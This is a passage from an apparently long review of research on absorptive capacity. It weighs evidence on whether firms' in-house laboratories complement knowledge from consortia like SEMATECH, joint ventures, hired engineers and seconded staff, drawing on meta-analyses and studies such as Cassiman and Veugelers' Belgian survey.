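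Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected to parts of this revision in 2007. Zahra and George had dropped the first step in Cohen and Levinthal's definition, recognising the value of outside knowledge, and started with acquiring it. Todorova and Durisin wanted to restore the recognition step because firms often overlook valuable knowledge, especially when their main customers have no use for it yet.

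Todorova and Durisin also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not the step after it. People can assimilate a finding that fits their existing ideas, but they have to change those ideas if it doesn't. For example, a chip maker that uses aluminium wiring could assimilate a report on purer aluminium, but a report in favour of copper might force it to rethink how it designs and makes the wiring. On this account, transformation belongs with assimilation in the potential half, and "realized" capacity is another name for exploitation. They doubted that studies of how firms create value could separate the two halves, since knowledge that a firm never uses earns it nothing.

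A consortium's members help choose its projects, so they should find it fairly easy to recognise that the results matter. Transformation may be harder. Staff at a laboratory that has spent ten years on aluminium know enough to judge a report on copper, but they also have the most to unlearn.

### The charge of reification

*The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (Lane, Koka and Pathak, 2006) analysed 289 papers from 14 journals. *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008) reports that only 64 of these discussed the concept fully and only four made a significant attempt to extend it. Most of the papers did not cite one another.

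People in a firm absorb knowledge by reading a report, arguing about it and trying it out. Lane and colleagues charged that scholars had come to take the concept of absorptive capacity for granted. Much of the literature had reified it, treating a process as a thing that a firm owns and using research spending to measure how much of it the firm had.

The citation counts prove little by themselves, since any famous article collects passing citations. The choice of measure is a more serious problem. If a study measures absorptive capacity by research spending and finds that firms with more of it hold more patents, it has found only that firms that do more research make more inventions. Research also produces results in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where firms absorb everything without effort.

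A study that uses research spending to measure a firm's ability to learn also cannot test whether the wish to learn leads firms to spend more on research. The argument would be circular unless the study measured the ability to learn separately from the spending. Two firms that each spend 5% of sales on research get the same score, even if one learns a great deal from a consortium and the other learns nothing. Cohen and Levinthal's own test, on spending from 1975 to 1977, avoided this circularity because they used features of industries to explain the spending.

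Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, report that most empirical studies used stand-ins for absorptive capacity, such as research spending or the number of research scientists, and that very few captured how it builds up over time. They also mapped the keywords of 1,213 publications from 1992 to 2005 that cited Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article. Most of this work dealt with rates of research in various industries, and hardly any keywords referred to managers or other individuals.

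They conclude that the field has not explained how a firm's ability to learn arises from what its employees know and do. They also say that researchers still need to study how much absorptive capacity is best. Until that question is settled, a consortium member cannot use the concept to decide how large a laboratory to keep.

Easterby-Smith and colleagues blame the lack of progress on statistical methods, which they think are better for testing a theory than for developing one. They instead followed three organisations closely for several years. One was a British internet company of about 200 employees, which they call WebCo. It bought ten other firms in three years, mostly to get cheap equipment and customers. The fifth firm it bought had a better way of selling to existing customers, while WebCo relied mainly on cold calls to find new ones.

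WebCo's managers understood the difference between the two methods but disagreed about which to use. The training manager wanted the new one and the sales manager defended the old one. Senior managers backed the training manager, and several of the sales staff left, including the sales manager. Within a year the training manager had left too. A consortium member might likewise understand a finding but leave it unused because some department would lose by it, and hiring more researchers would not solve that problem.

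In a related criticism of the wider literature, *Knowing, Power and Materiality* argues that most studies treat knowledge as a possession that people can hand over, and that few examine its connection with power. The WebCo case supports the point about power, but it concerns a dispute over sales methods, so it is limited evidence about laboratories, where the knowledge itself may be much harder to follow.

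### What the meta-analyses found

In their meta-analysis *The capacity to innovate*, Zou, Ertug and George (2018) pooled the results of 241 studies. They distinguished studies that measured absorptive capacity with surveys from those that used records, most often of research spending relative to firm size.

| Measure of absorptive capacity | Correlation with innovation | Correlation with financial results in the accounts |
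|---|---|---|
| Records, mostly research spending | 0.135 | −0.005 |
| Survey answers | 0.476 | 0.171 |

Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Calculated this way, absorptive capacity accounts for less than 2% of the variation in innovation when it is measured from records, and about 23% when it is measured from survey answers. In studies with several years of data on each firm, the correlation between record-based measures and innovation was only 0.041.

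Surveys probably exaggerate the connection between absorptive capacity and innovation. If the same manager rates how well a firm learns and how innovative it is, a high opinion of the firm will tend to raise both ratings. The results for financial performance suggest that this happens, since survey measures of absorptive capacity had a correlation of 0.364 with people's ratings of financial performance but only 0.171 with accounting figures.

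In the few survey studies that also recorded research spending, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.185, so they shared only about 3% of their variation. Zou and colleagues suggest that spending misses some parts of absorptive capacity. If they are right, a firm can be good at absorbing knowledge while doing fairly little research, and learning is a weak reason to keep a large laboratory. If spending is the better measure, absorptive capacity depends on the laboratory but has little connection with innovation.

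Both conclusions are weaker if, above some threshold, more researchers do not help a firm learn. Research spending would then poorly predict learning among firms above the threshold, even though each firm would still need enough researchers to reach it.

*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) divides absorptive capacity into a firm's investment in building knowledge, the knowledge it already has, and its procedures for spreading knowledge internally. Investment was the most common measure and had the smallest average effect. Part of its effect on performance did not come through acquiring knowledge or innovating, so firms may get some of the return on their research in other ways. Zou and colleagues, who did not divide the concept, found that innovation and knowledge transfer accounted for the whole effect of absorptive capacity on financial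 performance.

Cohen and Levinthal expected absorptive capacity to accumulate, which might suggest that older firms have more of it. Zou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.040 between firm age and absorptive capacity. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the correlation is tiny and an old firm may be new to the field it now works in.

The benefits of absorptive capacity also vary between settings. Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues (2024), in *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment*, pooled 145 studies of 434,985 firms. The average effect on innovation was twice as large in low-tech manufacturing and services as in high-tech industries. This fits poorly with Cohen and Levinthal's expectation that a firm's own research would matter more for learning where knowledge is complex and changes fast. But it may only be because nearly all high-tech firms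 already know enough to follow their field, and so differ too little for a study to detect much effect.

The effect was weaker in North America and Europe, where the law protects intellectual property strongly. According to Volberda and colleagues, Zahra and George had expected strong protection to make absorptive capacity more profitable. Both could be true, since protection limits what a firm can take from others but also makes the firm's own products harder to copy.

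Stettler and colleagues also found that the effect was almost twice as large in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years. They attribute this to better communication technology and more information sharing. However, surveys produce larger correlations than spending figures, so comparisons between periods, regions or industries could mislead if the mix of measures differs.

Absorptive capacity was also more closely associated with bringing products to market than with invention. This is consistent with the idea that firms use it to apply other people's findings, but learning may still be only a by-product of laboratories they keep for other reasons.

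### Other reasons to keep a laboratory

A firm that depends on secrecy and lead time has to do its most valuable research privately. It would choose subjects where being ahead of the other members is profitable, and keep those subjects out of the consortium. A firm that did research to learn from the consortium would instead choose subjects close to the shared programme.

**The hazards of contracting.** A firm could pay an outside laboratory to do research, but neither side can fully describe the result in advance, so they may have to renegotiate later. By then the firm may depend on the laboratory's staff and equipment, and the laboratory can demand more money. It might also use what it has learned to help the firm's competitors. Oliver Williamson and other economists of contracting argue that such risks lead firms to do work themselves. A consortium reduces some of the risks by giving members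 joint control, but one member usually cannot order it to put that member's problem first. The next section uses Mowery's history of contract research to consider how much of this work firms can buy.

**Complementary assets.** In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece argued that inventors often earn less from an invention than other firms do because it needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and repair services, and the firms that control these assets may take most of the profit. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but left the business within about eight years. Competitors such as General Electric had more experience selling and servicing medical equipment.

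If all members of a consortium receive the same findings, much of the profit should go to those with the best complementary assets. Each member then has reason to do research that makes the findings work in its own factories. But a firm with excellent factories and a large sales force might leave the inventing to others. Teece's argument therefore better explains why a firm would adapt findings in-house than why it would try to make discoveries there.

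An in-house laboratory can give a firm bargaining power, because a member that could manage without the consortium can demand more from it. Suppose two firms earn 20 a year from joint research, would earn nothing alone, and split the gain evenly, so each gets 10. If one of them had a laboratory that would let it earn 6 alone, it could ask for that 6 plus half of the remaining 14, or 13 in all. The laboratory would pay for itself if it cost less than 3 a year to keep ready, even if the firm never learned anything from it.

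A laboratory kept for bargaining power would probably duplicate the consortium's work, as one kept for learning might. Unlike the latter, it would need to be good enough to replace the consortium, and the other members would have to know that. SEMATECH set its dues by a formula, so its members had less to bargain over, although they could still disagree about which projects to fund.

Much development work is for products that only one firm sells, such as the chips that each SEMATECH member designed for itself. A consortium has little reason to pay for work that only one member can use.

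The line between absorptive capacity and ordinary development is unclear, because Cohen and Levinthal's definition includes applying outside knowledge. If all work that fits a shared finding to a firm's own product counts as absorption, so does much ordinary development. The claim that firms keep laboratories in order to absorb knowledge would then be very hard to disprove.

Changes in a firm's circumstances could help distinguish these explanations from learning. For each explanation, the table shows what should happen to a laboratory kept for that reason and to one kept to learn from the consortium.

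| Reason for the laboratory | Change that would test it | Effect if this is the reason | Effect if the reason is learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Patents become easier to enforce | Shrinks, because sharing is safer | No direct effect |
| Hazards of contracting | More outside laboratories compete for the firm's business | Shrinks, because the firm depends less on any one of them | Little effect, because the firm still has to understand the results |
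| Complementary assets | A shared project ends with a usable result | Grows while the firm adapts the result to its factories | Shrinks, because there is less new work to follow |
| Bargaining power | The consortium fixes all dues and voting rights | Shrinks, because there is less to bargain over | No direct effect |
| Work specific to one product | The consortium closes | Stays about the same | Shrinks, because there is less to learn |

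The closure of a consortium would be especially informative, because a member that had replaced its own research with shared research should enlarge its laboratory afterwards. Total research budgets might not show this change, since a firm could cut the staff who followed the consortium's work and hire the same number to redo it. A good test would therefore need data on spending for each project.

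## Do in-house research and outside knowledge raise each other's value?

If a firm's laboratory helps it absorb a consortium's findings, as Cohen and Levinthal argue, joining should make the laboratory more valuable. Economists would call in-house and shared research complements in this case, because more of one raises the return to the other. They would call them substitutes if shared research can replace the firm's own, since joining should then make the laboratory less valuable.

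### A test with four numbers

Suppose a firm earns 10 with no laboratory and no outside knowledge, 14 with only a laboratory, and 13 with only outside knowledge. The laboratory alone adds 4 and outside knowledge alone adds 3, so a firm with both would earn 17 if neither affected the other. If it earns 20, the two are complements, because the laboratory adds 7 when the firm has outside knowledge and only 4 when it does not. If it earns 15, they are substitutes, because the laboratory adds only 2 when the firm has outside knowledge.

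Cassiman and Veugelers (2003), in *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, write the condition for complements as

Π(1, 1) − Π(0, 1) ≥ Π(1, 0) − Π(0, 0).

Here Π is the firm's performance. In each bracket, the first number is 1 if the firm does in-house research, and the second is 1 if it acquires outside knowledge. Each is 0 otherwise.

Whether a firm should keep its laboratory also depends on what the laboratory costs. At a cost of 1, the laboratory is worth keeping even if in-house research and outside knowledge are substitutes, while at a cost of 8 it should be closed even if they are complements. Access to outside knowledge is the reason to keep the laboratory only if the cost is between what the laboratory adds alone (here 4) and what it adds in combination with outside knowledge (here 7).

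### Why it proves little that firms do both

Many firms both do research and acquire knowledge from outside. Each activity might make the other more valuable, but a third factor could also lead firms to do both. For example, able managers may build good laboratories and find good partners, and a field full of opportunities gives a firm reason to invent and to buy inventions.

Comparing the firms' results does not remove the problem of selection. Firms choose what to do, and those that choose differently may also differ in other ways that affect their results. Suppose a firm earns 10 with neither a laboratory nor outside knowledge, a laboratory always adds 4, outside knowledge always adds 3, and good management adds 5 by itself. If the well-managed firms are the ones that do both, firms will earn 10 with neither, 14 with only a laboratory, 13 with only outside knowledge, and 22 with both.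 To a researcher who cannot observe management, combining the two activities will seem to add 5 more than the sum of their separate effects, although neither activity affects the value of the other.

Selection can also hide complementarity. Firms near a good university may acquire outside knowledge easily, while remote firms have to rely on their own laboratories. Few firms would then do both, even if those that did gained a great deal.

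One way around the problem is to find something that directly affects only one of the two activities. Cassiman and Veugelers use the example of secrecy. A firm that can keep its findings secret profits more from its own research, so it does more of it. If the firm then also buys more technology, and secrecy does not directly make that technology more profitable, the extra buying must result from the extra research.

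### Contract laboratories and biotechnology alliances

The economic historian David Mowery examined an early version of the question in a 1983 study of contract research in American manufacturing between 1900 and 1940. He found that independent laboratories mostly complemented firms' in-house research rather than replacing it. Firms without research staff could hire these laboratories for fairly standard work, such as testing materials, but had trouble using them for anything more complex.

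This fits the idea that a firm needs its own staff to specify a problem and understand the answer. It also fits an explanation based on the hazards of contracting, because complex work is the hardest to describe in a contract. Firms with laboratories were also probably larger and more interested in technology to begin with, so they may have had more complex problems to send out.

Arora and Gambardella's 1990 study of large chemical and drug companies is similarly limited, because it did not measure whether companies that combined in-house and outside knowledge performed better. It found that companies with many outside links of one type tended to have many of the other types. According to Cassiman and Veugelers, this remained true after Arora and Gambardella corrected for the companies' characteristics, and companies with more patents were more active in every combination of links, which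 connects in-house knowledge with outside knowledge.

In a 1994 paper on biotechnology, Arora and Gambardella distinguished between using in-house knowledge to judge which outside projects are worth having and using it to benefit from the projects chosen. They measured the first ability by a company's scientific knowledge and the second by its technological knowledge, and found support for both. A consortium member has less need to judge projects, because it receives a project's results whether or not it would have chosen that project.

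Studies of single industries and innovations mostly agree that in-house research helps. Christopher Freeman (1991) examined why 40 innovations succeeded and stressed the combination of outside expertise and in-house basic research. Franco Malerba (1985) found that firms that bought integrated-circuit technology from outside without building related research skills suffered a lasting disadvantage. This resembles lockout, although the firms that chose to buy may already have been weak.

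### Belgian manufacturers

Cassiman and Veugelers applied the four-number test to firms in a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturing. Of the 714 firms that responded, 445 said they were innovating, and 269 of those answered every question the study needed. Cassiman and Veugelers counted a firm as acquiring outside knowledge if it licensed technology, paid for outside research or advice, took over another company for its technology, or hired away skilled staff. They measured performance by the share of 1992 sales that came from products introduced or substantially improved since 1990.

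| | Number of firms | Share of sales from new products |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |
| Own research only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Outside knowledge only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Both | 178 | 20.5% |

Acquiring outside knowledge was associated with a share 7.0 points higher among firms with their own research and 5.2 points lower among firms without it. The 12.2-point gap between these differences is the estimate of complementarity. After allowing for industry, size, exports and spending on innovation, the estimate rises to 12.8 points and is then statistically significant.

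The estimate depends heavily on the two groups of 16 firms. Shares varied so much between firms that the average for a group that size could easily be 5 points too high or too low. Firms doing neither also did better than firms doing only one, which is strange. Cassiman and Veugelers explain that most of the 16 firms in the "neither" group had bought equipment or received knowledge informally, so the label is not quite accurate.

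To correct for selection, Cassiman and Veugelers predicted what each firm would do from characteristics such as its size, and used the predictions in place of its actual choice. The evidence for complementarity then disappeared. The estimate fell from 12.8 points to about 4 with one prediction method and to about −18 with another, and neither figure could be distinguished from zero. Cassiman and Veugelers blame the predictions, which were right for only 61% and 56% of firms, and that seems fair. The two estimates differ so much that the test provides very little evidence either way, so the original result remains uncorrected for selection.

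The evidence on secrecy is more favorable to complementarity. Firms that could protect their innovations through secrecy, lead time or complexity were more likely to do research, and also somewhat more likely to acquire outside knowledge. This supports complementarity if such protection has no direct effect on whether firms buy knowledge. But a firm with a long lead over its rivals can also earn more from a technology it has licensed, so it would have a reason to buy even without a laboratory.

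Cassiman and Veugelers also looked for what leads firms to combine in-house research with buying outside knowledge. Firms that relied more on basic research were more likely to do both. Once the analysis included this and other firm characteristics, no correlation remained between the two activities. They conclude that reliance on basic research is a source of complementarity, but the same result would appear if it led firms to do each activity for separate reasons.

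The measure of basic research is also indirect, because it records how important universities and research institutes were to a firm as sources of information, compared with suppliers and customers. A firm could score highly by reading university research without doing any itself. In the published article, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (2006), Cassiman and Veugelers put more weight on such features of a firm's strategy and argue that including them also improves the test of performance.

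### Spending on learning

None of these studies separates what a laboratory spends on following other people's work from what it spends on its own. James Adams asked laboratories for both figures in a survey that led to *Learning, internal research, and spillovers* (2006). Managers supplied data for 1991 and 1996 on about 220 laboratories at American firms in chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment.

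In 1996 the average laboratory spent 1.6% of its budget directly on learning about other companies' research and 0.8% on learning about university research. These figures cover expenses such as conferences, journals and consultants. Adams then assumed that scientists with doctorates spend a fifth of their time learning, which raised the total to 4.6%.

These sums were small but strongly associated with patents. Laboratories that spent 10% more on learning about industrial research had about 1.6% more patents, and those that spent 10% more on their own research had about 3.1% more. Taken literally, a dollar spent on learning would produce well over ten times as many patents as a dollar spent on research, which is hard to believe. Adams suspects that managers left out much of the learning that happens during ordinary research. A chemist who reads a rival's paper during an experiment, for example,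 does not record that time separately.

Adams found no reliable link between spending on learning and the value of new products or cost savings. The patent results also cannot show whether learning and research are complements, because Adams used a formula that multiplies them together, so more of one always raises the return to the other.

Laboratories spent about 5.5% more on their own research where there was 10% more university research in the fields they considered important. Where there was more industrial research, they spent a little more on learning about it but hardly changed their other research. A consortium's findings are more like industrial research than university research, so this evidence suggests that its members would spend a little more on learning and hardly change their other research.

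The result for universities may partly reflect selection. Managers chose which fields counted as important, and those at ambitious laboratories would probably name large, well-funded ones. Arora and colleagues used politically driven changes in federal research budgets, which individual firms did not choose, and found that university publications had little effect on the average firm's research.

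### Industries that are catching up

Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen looked for complementarity in productivity growth. An industry can grow by making its own discoveries or by adopting methods already in use in the leading country. If research also helps it to adopt them, the benefit of research should be larger in industries that are further behind. A simple version of the idea is

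growth = aR + bG + cRG,

where R is the industry's research spending, G is its distance behind the leader, and a, b and c are numbers to estimate. If c is positive, research and outside knowledge are complements.

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.02 and c is 0.01, with research (R) and the gap behind the leader (G) in percent. An industry that is level with the leader and does no research does not grow. Research of 5% alone adds 1.0 point of growth, and being 40% behind alone adds 0.8. Together they produce 3.8% growth, 2.0 points more than the sum of the separate effects.

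In a 2004 study of industries in twelve OECD countries, Griffith and colleagues found that research helped industries both innovate and catch up. Their model in *R&D and absorptive capacity* implies that many studies underestimate what society gains from research, because they leave out how it helps in absorbing other people's discoveries.

This is good evidence that somebody in an industry needs to do research, but it does not show that every firm does. Five firms that share one laboratory could report the same total as five firms with a small laboratory each, so the finding is compatible with a consortium whose central laboratory absorbs outside knowledge for everyone. The finding also concerns catching up with a leader, whereas members of a consortium may already be at the frontier.

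### Relying too much on outside technology

Almost no firm could rely on its own research alone. IBM, for many years a leader in patenting, received only 1.7% of the US patents awarded in 2007. Rothaermel and Alexandre (2009) give this example in *Ambidexterity in Technology Sourcing* and ask how much of its technology a firm should get from outside. They surveyed 141 American manufacturers in 1999, which on average got about half of their technology from outside, and tracked the firms' patents and return on equity from 2000 to 2003.

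Both measures first rose and then fell as the outside share increased, so firms did best with a mixture. This pattern doesn't establish complementarity, because a mixture can be best for another reason. Suppose a firm divides 100 units of effort between in-house and outside technology, and its output follows one of two possible formulas.

| In-house / outside | √(in-house × outside) | √in-house + √outside |
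|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 40 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 20 / 80 | 40 | 13.4 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

In-house research and outside technology are complements only in the first formula. In the second, an extra unit of outside technology adds the same amount however much research the firm does, and a mixture is best only because each activity has diminishing returns.

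Rothaermel and Alexandre's stronger evidence is that the curve was steeper for firms that spent more on research. Those firms gained more from moving towards a balance, as they would if their research helped them use outside technology. They also lost more by going past it. A consortium member that had a large laboratory but got almost all its technology from the consortium would be past the balance and exposed to this larger loss.

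The result may depend on a single company. The 141 firms in the sample spent an average of $7.3 million on research, with a standard deviation of $65 million. Those figures are possible only if one firm accounted for more than half of the total spending.

The results also changed when Rothaermel and Alexandre separated familiar technology from technology new to the firm. Up to a point, firms had more patents if they developed familiar technology themselves and got new technology from outside. Return on equity showed no comparable pattern. If the patent results are right, a consortium would do better to work on subjects its members have not yet mastered and let members improve existing methods themselves.

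Two other studies found similar limits. Keld Laursen and Ammon Salter (2006) found that firms innovated more when they searched beyond a few outside sources, but that the gain diminished as they added more. Luca Berchicci (2013) found that among Italian manufacturers, getting a larger share of research from outside helped up to a point and then hurt, and that the harm was greater for firms with more research capacity of their own. Such firms have more to lose when they replace their own research with somebody else's.

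### Members of research joint ventures

The studies so far mix joint research with licences, takeovers and hiring. *R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, 2022) looks only at joint ventures. It starts from a method that Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen developed to separate two effects of other firms' research. That research can teach a firm something, and it can help competitors take the firm's customers.

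The method measures how close two firms are in technology by comparing the mix of fields in which they hold patents. For each firm, it then adds up all other firms' research, weighted by closeness. If one company spends 100 on research and has a closeness of 0.5 to the firm, and another spends 300 and has a closeness of 0.1, the firm's relevant outside research is 50 + 30 = 80. A second total, weighted by how much the firms sell in the same industries, measures research by rivals.

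Banal-Estañol and colleagues applied this to large American companies between 1985 and 2000. Of the 830 companies in the original data, 185 took part in a total of 458 ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act. The table shows their main estimates as the effect of a 10% increase in other firms' research. Market value is measured relative to the firm's assets.

| Whose research increases by 10% | Firm affected | Market value | Own research |
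|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with similar technology | Non-member | +2.5% | −2.1% |
| | Member | +3.1% | −2.6% |
| Product-market rivals | Non-member | −0.8% | about 0 |
| | Member | −0.5% | +0.6% |

Members gained more than non-members from research in similar technologies, which Banal-Estañol and colleagues take as a sign that members absorb outside knowledge better. They report no significance test for this difference. Members also lost less than non-members from research by rivals, and the paper reports that this difference is statistically significant.

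The last column fits poorly with the idea that outside knowledge makes a laboratory more valuable. Members cut their own research when firms with similar technology did more. This is the only one of the column's four figures that is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only weakly. Banal-Estañol and colleagues explain that members can do less research because they absorb more. On this reading, joint ventures improve absorption, which lets firms spend less on their own laboratories, as supporters of pooling hoped.

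Research by a firm's partners had an additional effect, which the table leaves out. When partners sold in the same markets, a member cut its research further and its market value rose. Banal-Estañol and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the partners stopped duplicating each other's work or agreed to compete less hard in research. When partners had similar technology, the member cut its research by less than it did in response to other firms' research.

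These partner effects look fragile. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite of both. Members spent less when technologically similar partners did more research, and relatively more when competing partners did. The two versions use the same companies and ventures but model the decision to join differently. In both versions, members gain more market value from similar firms and lose less to rivals.

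Selection is a serious concern here as well, because larger firms, firms that spent more on research and firms with more patents were more likely to join a venture. Banal-Estañol and colleagues model that decision, but their main analysis has to assume that these characteristics affect a firm's value only by making it more likely to join, which is hard to accept. When they let the characteristics affect value directly, several of them did. The difference between members and non-members in what they gained from similar technology then kept its sign but shrank by about two thirds.

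Even a perfect correction would not show whether in-house research and outside knowledge raise each other's value, because the study compares members with non-members and does not test whether members with bigger laboratories gained more from their ventures. A higher market value might also reflect easier collusion, which Sovinsky and Helland found to be one reason firms join.

### Copper wiring

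Kwanghui Lim's 2009 study of copper wiring in chips suggests why the statistical results are so mixed. Lim traced how the major chip makers learned to replace aluminium with copper, and concluded that absorptive capacity depends on the kind of knowledge a firm is trying to absorb.

Some of the knowledge the chip makers needed was general science, such as how copper behaves in contact with silicon. They could keep up with this by employing scientists and working with universities. Some was specific to putting copper on a chip, and firms learned that mainly by researching the problem. The rest was built into equipment and materials, and firms could get it by working closely with suppliers.

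In-house research and outside knowledge were therefore complements for the second kind of knowledge, and much less so for the third. A pioneer needed years of research on copper, while a company that waited until suppliers sold equipment for it needed less research but came to market later. Any study that pools these cases will find an average that describes neither company.

A consortium can influence whether in-house research and outside knowledge raise each other's value for its members. A consortium that works with equipment makers, as SEMATECH did, leaves less work for its members' laboratories than one that only issues reports.

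### Cause, and the size of the laboratory

Firms that do research generally use more outside knowledge, and usually get more from it. Researchers have found this in different countries and decades, using different measures. It is much less certain that the research is the cause. The Belgian result no longer held when researchers tried to correct for selection, and the result for joint ventures depends on doubtful assumptions. The comparison of "paper twins" described earlier does not establish cause either, because inventors who do research may be more capable.

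To measure complementarity properly, a study needs one outside factor that changes how much a firm can learn from others and an unrelated one that changes how much research it does. Arora and colleagues used federal research budgets for the first. Research tax credits, which American states have introduced at different times and rates, could serve as the second. If in-house research and outside knowledge are complements, firms in states with generous credits should benefit more when federal funding rises for a science they use.

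There is least evidence on how large a laboratory a firm needs. Cassiman and Veugelers counted any firm with a research budget as doing research, whether its laboratory had 2 people or 500, so their test could show whether having a laboratory helps but not whether a larger one helps more.

If learning takes 4.6% of a laboratory's budget, as Adams's survey roughly suggests, a firm with 500 researchers uses the equivalent of 23 of them to follow outside work. In Wiethaus's model, learning took about 21% of the partners' research budgets, which would be equivalent to 105 researchers. If people can absorb findings without doing research of their own, then the wish to learn explains only a small part of a typical laboratory. If they cannot, the 23 would also have to work on problems close to the ones they follow, and the firm would need to pay for that research too.

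## Can the ability to learn be hired, bought or automated?

A firm that needs 23 people to follow outside research might do without a standing laboratory if it could hire them when a useful finding appears, borrow them from a consortium, or buy a company that already employs them. Cohen and Levinthal thought hiring, consultants and acquisitions would each work poorly when a firm has to combine the new ability with the rest of its business.

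Outsiders may understand the science, but they lack knowledge of the firm's products and routines that people get only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal add that some people must have both kinds of knowledge. They quote a 1977 source that defended on these grounds AT&T's decision to keep Bell Labs inside the company.

This is a better argument for keeping experienced staff than for keeping a laboratory, because engineers in the firm's factories know its products and routines too.

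### How long newcomers take to fit in

Cohen and Levinthal cite *Integrating New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1982), which concluded that new research staff take a considerable time to become part of an organisation. An earlier version, *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (1981), describes the laboratory of an American chemical company. The data apparently come from the same 345 professionals whose conversations Katz and Tushman used to study gatekeepers.

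Of the 243 people who answered a questionnaire about their background, 68 had joined within the past two years. These newcomers published more than the veterans (0.43 papers a year against 0.16) and talked to outsiders as often, but they talked less to colleagues.

Newcomers had fewer contacts than veterans, and this mattered most in development. New development engineers had less than a third of the veterans' contact with other divisions of the laboratory, and only a sixth where markets or technology were changing fast. Development projects went better when their staff talked more with other divisions and with production and marketing, so newcomers lacked the contacts that seemed to help most. New researchers also had few contacts in other divisions, but Lee and Allen found no sign that this hurt research projects. It is probably easier for a firm to hire somebody to follow the science than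 somebody to turn it into a product.

Lee and Allen took their figure for how long new staff need to integrate, about two years, from a 1971 dissertation rather than measuring it themselves, and used it to decide who counted as new. They also cite a study in which new staff were most creative in their first three years but took at least four or five to become most useful overall. That is slow for chip makers, given that an executive quoted by Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, gave a new factory a useful life of only five years.

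### What hired engineers bring

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer relied less on its own past work, the engineer's expertise differed greatly from the employer's, and the engineer worked outside the employer's core technologies.

Hiring transferred less knowledge in firms' core technologies than in other areas, which is surprising if people learn best what is close to what they already know. One explanation is that, outside the core technologies, a hired expert already has the background the firm lacks and can use it without teaching anybody. The finding is discouraging for a consortium member that wants to replace its laboratory with recruits, because shared research often concerns the members' core technologies.

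Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied who uses the knowledge a recruit brings. They counted how often firms' patents cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, and compared the change with that for similar patents by other inventors. Hiring was associated with an increase of about 202% in these citations. Of every six additional citations, roughly three came from the recruit's own new patents, one from the recruit's collaborators and two from everyone else at the firm.

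The recruit's share stayed high for years, although it would be expected to fall as colleagues learned. The firm has therefore gained the use of the recruit's knowledge more than it has learned anything itself, and it could lose much of that knowledge if the recruit leaves. The recruit can also demand much of the benefit in pay. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that firms may hire people in fields they already plan to enter, so hiring may not have caused the whole increase.

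Samsung is the best case for buying the ability to learn. According to *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), it entered the memory-chip business in 1983 with little background in it. It licensed a design from Micron, which was reluctant to reveal important know-how. Samsung also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers from IBM, Intel and other firms. Korean chip makers sometimes paid such recruits three or four times what their own chief executives earned.

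Samsung's new laboratory mastered the licensed chip within six months of the company's entry, although competitors had predicted it would take more than three years. Ten months later it had its own design for the next generation. Hiring gave Samsung absorptive capacity much faster than Cohen and Levinthal's work would suggest, perhaps because the company had few established routines in memory chips for the recruits to learn. But Samsung hired these people to staff a laboratory, and by 1987 the company employed 966 researchers and spent 12.6% of sales on R&D.

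Song and colleagues also examined the patents of 28 engineers who moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan. The engineers kept building on their former employers' inventions. They also cited other work from the same American region somewhat more than expected, but that difference could be due to chance.

In Taiwan, a government research institute served as a shared laboratory for private firms. It licensed foreign technology for them, learned to use it, and often spun off the project as a new company with staff and equipment. UMC and TSMC, two of the country's leading chip makers, began this way. A consortium could do the same for new firms, but an established member would still have to fit any staff it received from the consortium into its existing business.

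### Lending staff and getting them back

A consortium member can avoid the newcomer's problem by sending its own engineers to learn and then taking them back. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected rotating staff to carry "technical and practical knowledge back to parent firms". In March 1991, members had an average of about 15 people each on loan to the consortium, with a range of 2 to 38, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Since stays typically lasted two years, an average member would have got back seven or eight people a year.

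For *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO interviewed 19 of 79 engineers and managers who had returned from SEMATECH to their companies, and 14 called their stay valuable or very valuable. Two of the seven executives GAO interviewed disagreed with the view that personal contact was the best way to transfer technology. One preferred workshops and seminars, and the other preferred written reports. Executives named methods their companies had adopted, such as ways to evaluate equipment, but the interviews do not show whether the companies learned them from returning staff or from reports.

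Members also decided what the borrowed staff could learn from one another. Ham and colleagues report that chip makers were reluctant to share the manufacturing processes that gave them an advantage, so in its second year SEMATECH turned towards projects with equipment suppliers. Lending staff can spread knowledge about machines that every member buys, but not about processes that a member keeps out of the consortium.

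Universities provide better evidence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an American research funder, borrows academics to run its grant reviews, usually for one or two years. *Learning by Seconding*, by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, looks at 37 who returned. It compares their colleagues who had won no NSF money in the preceding years with similar scientists in departments to which nobody had returned. The colleagues each raised about $138,000 more, mostly in the second and third years.

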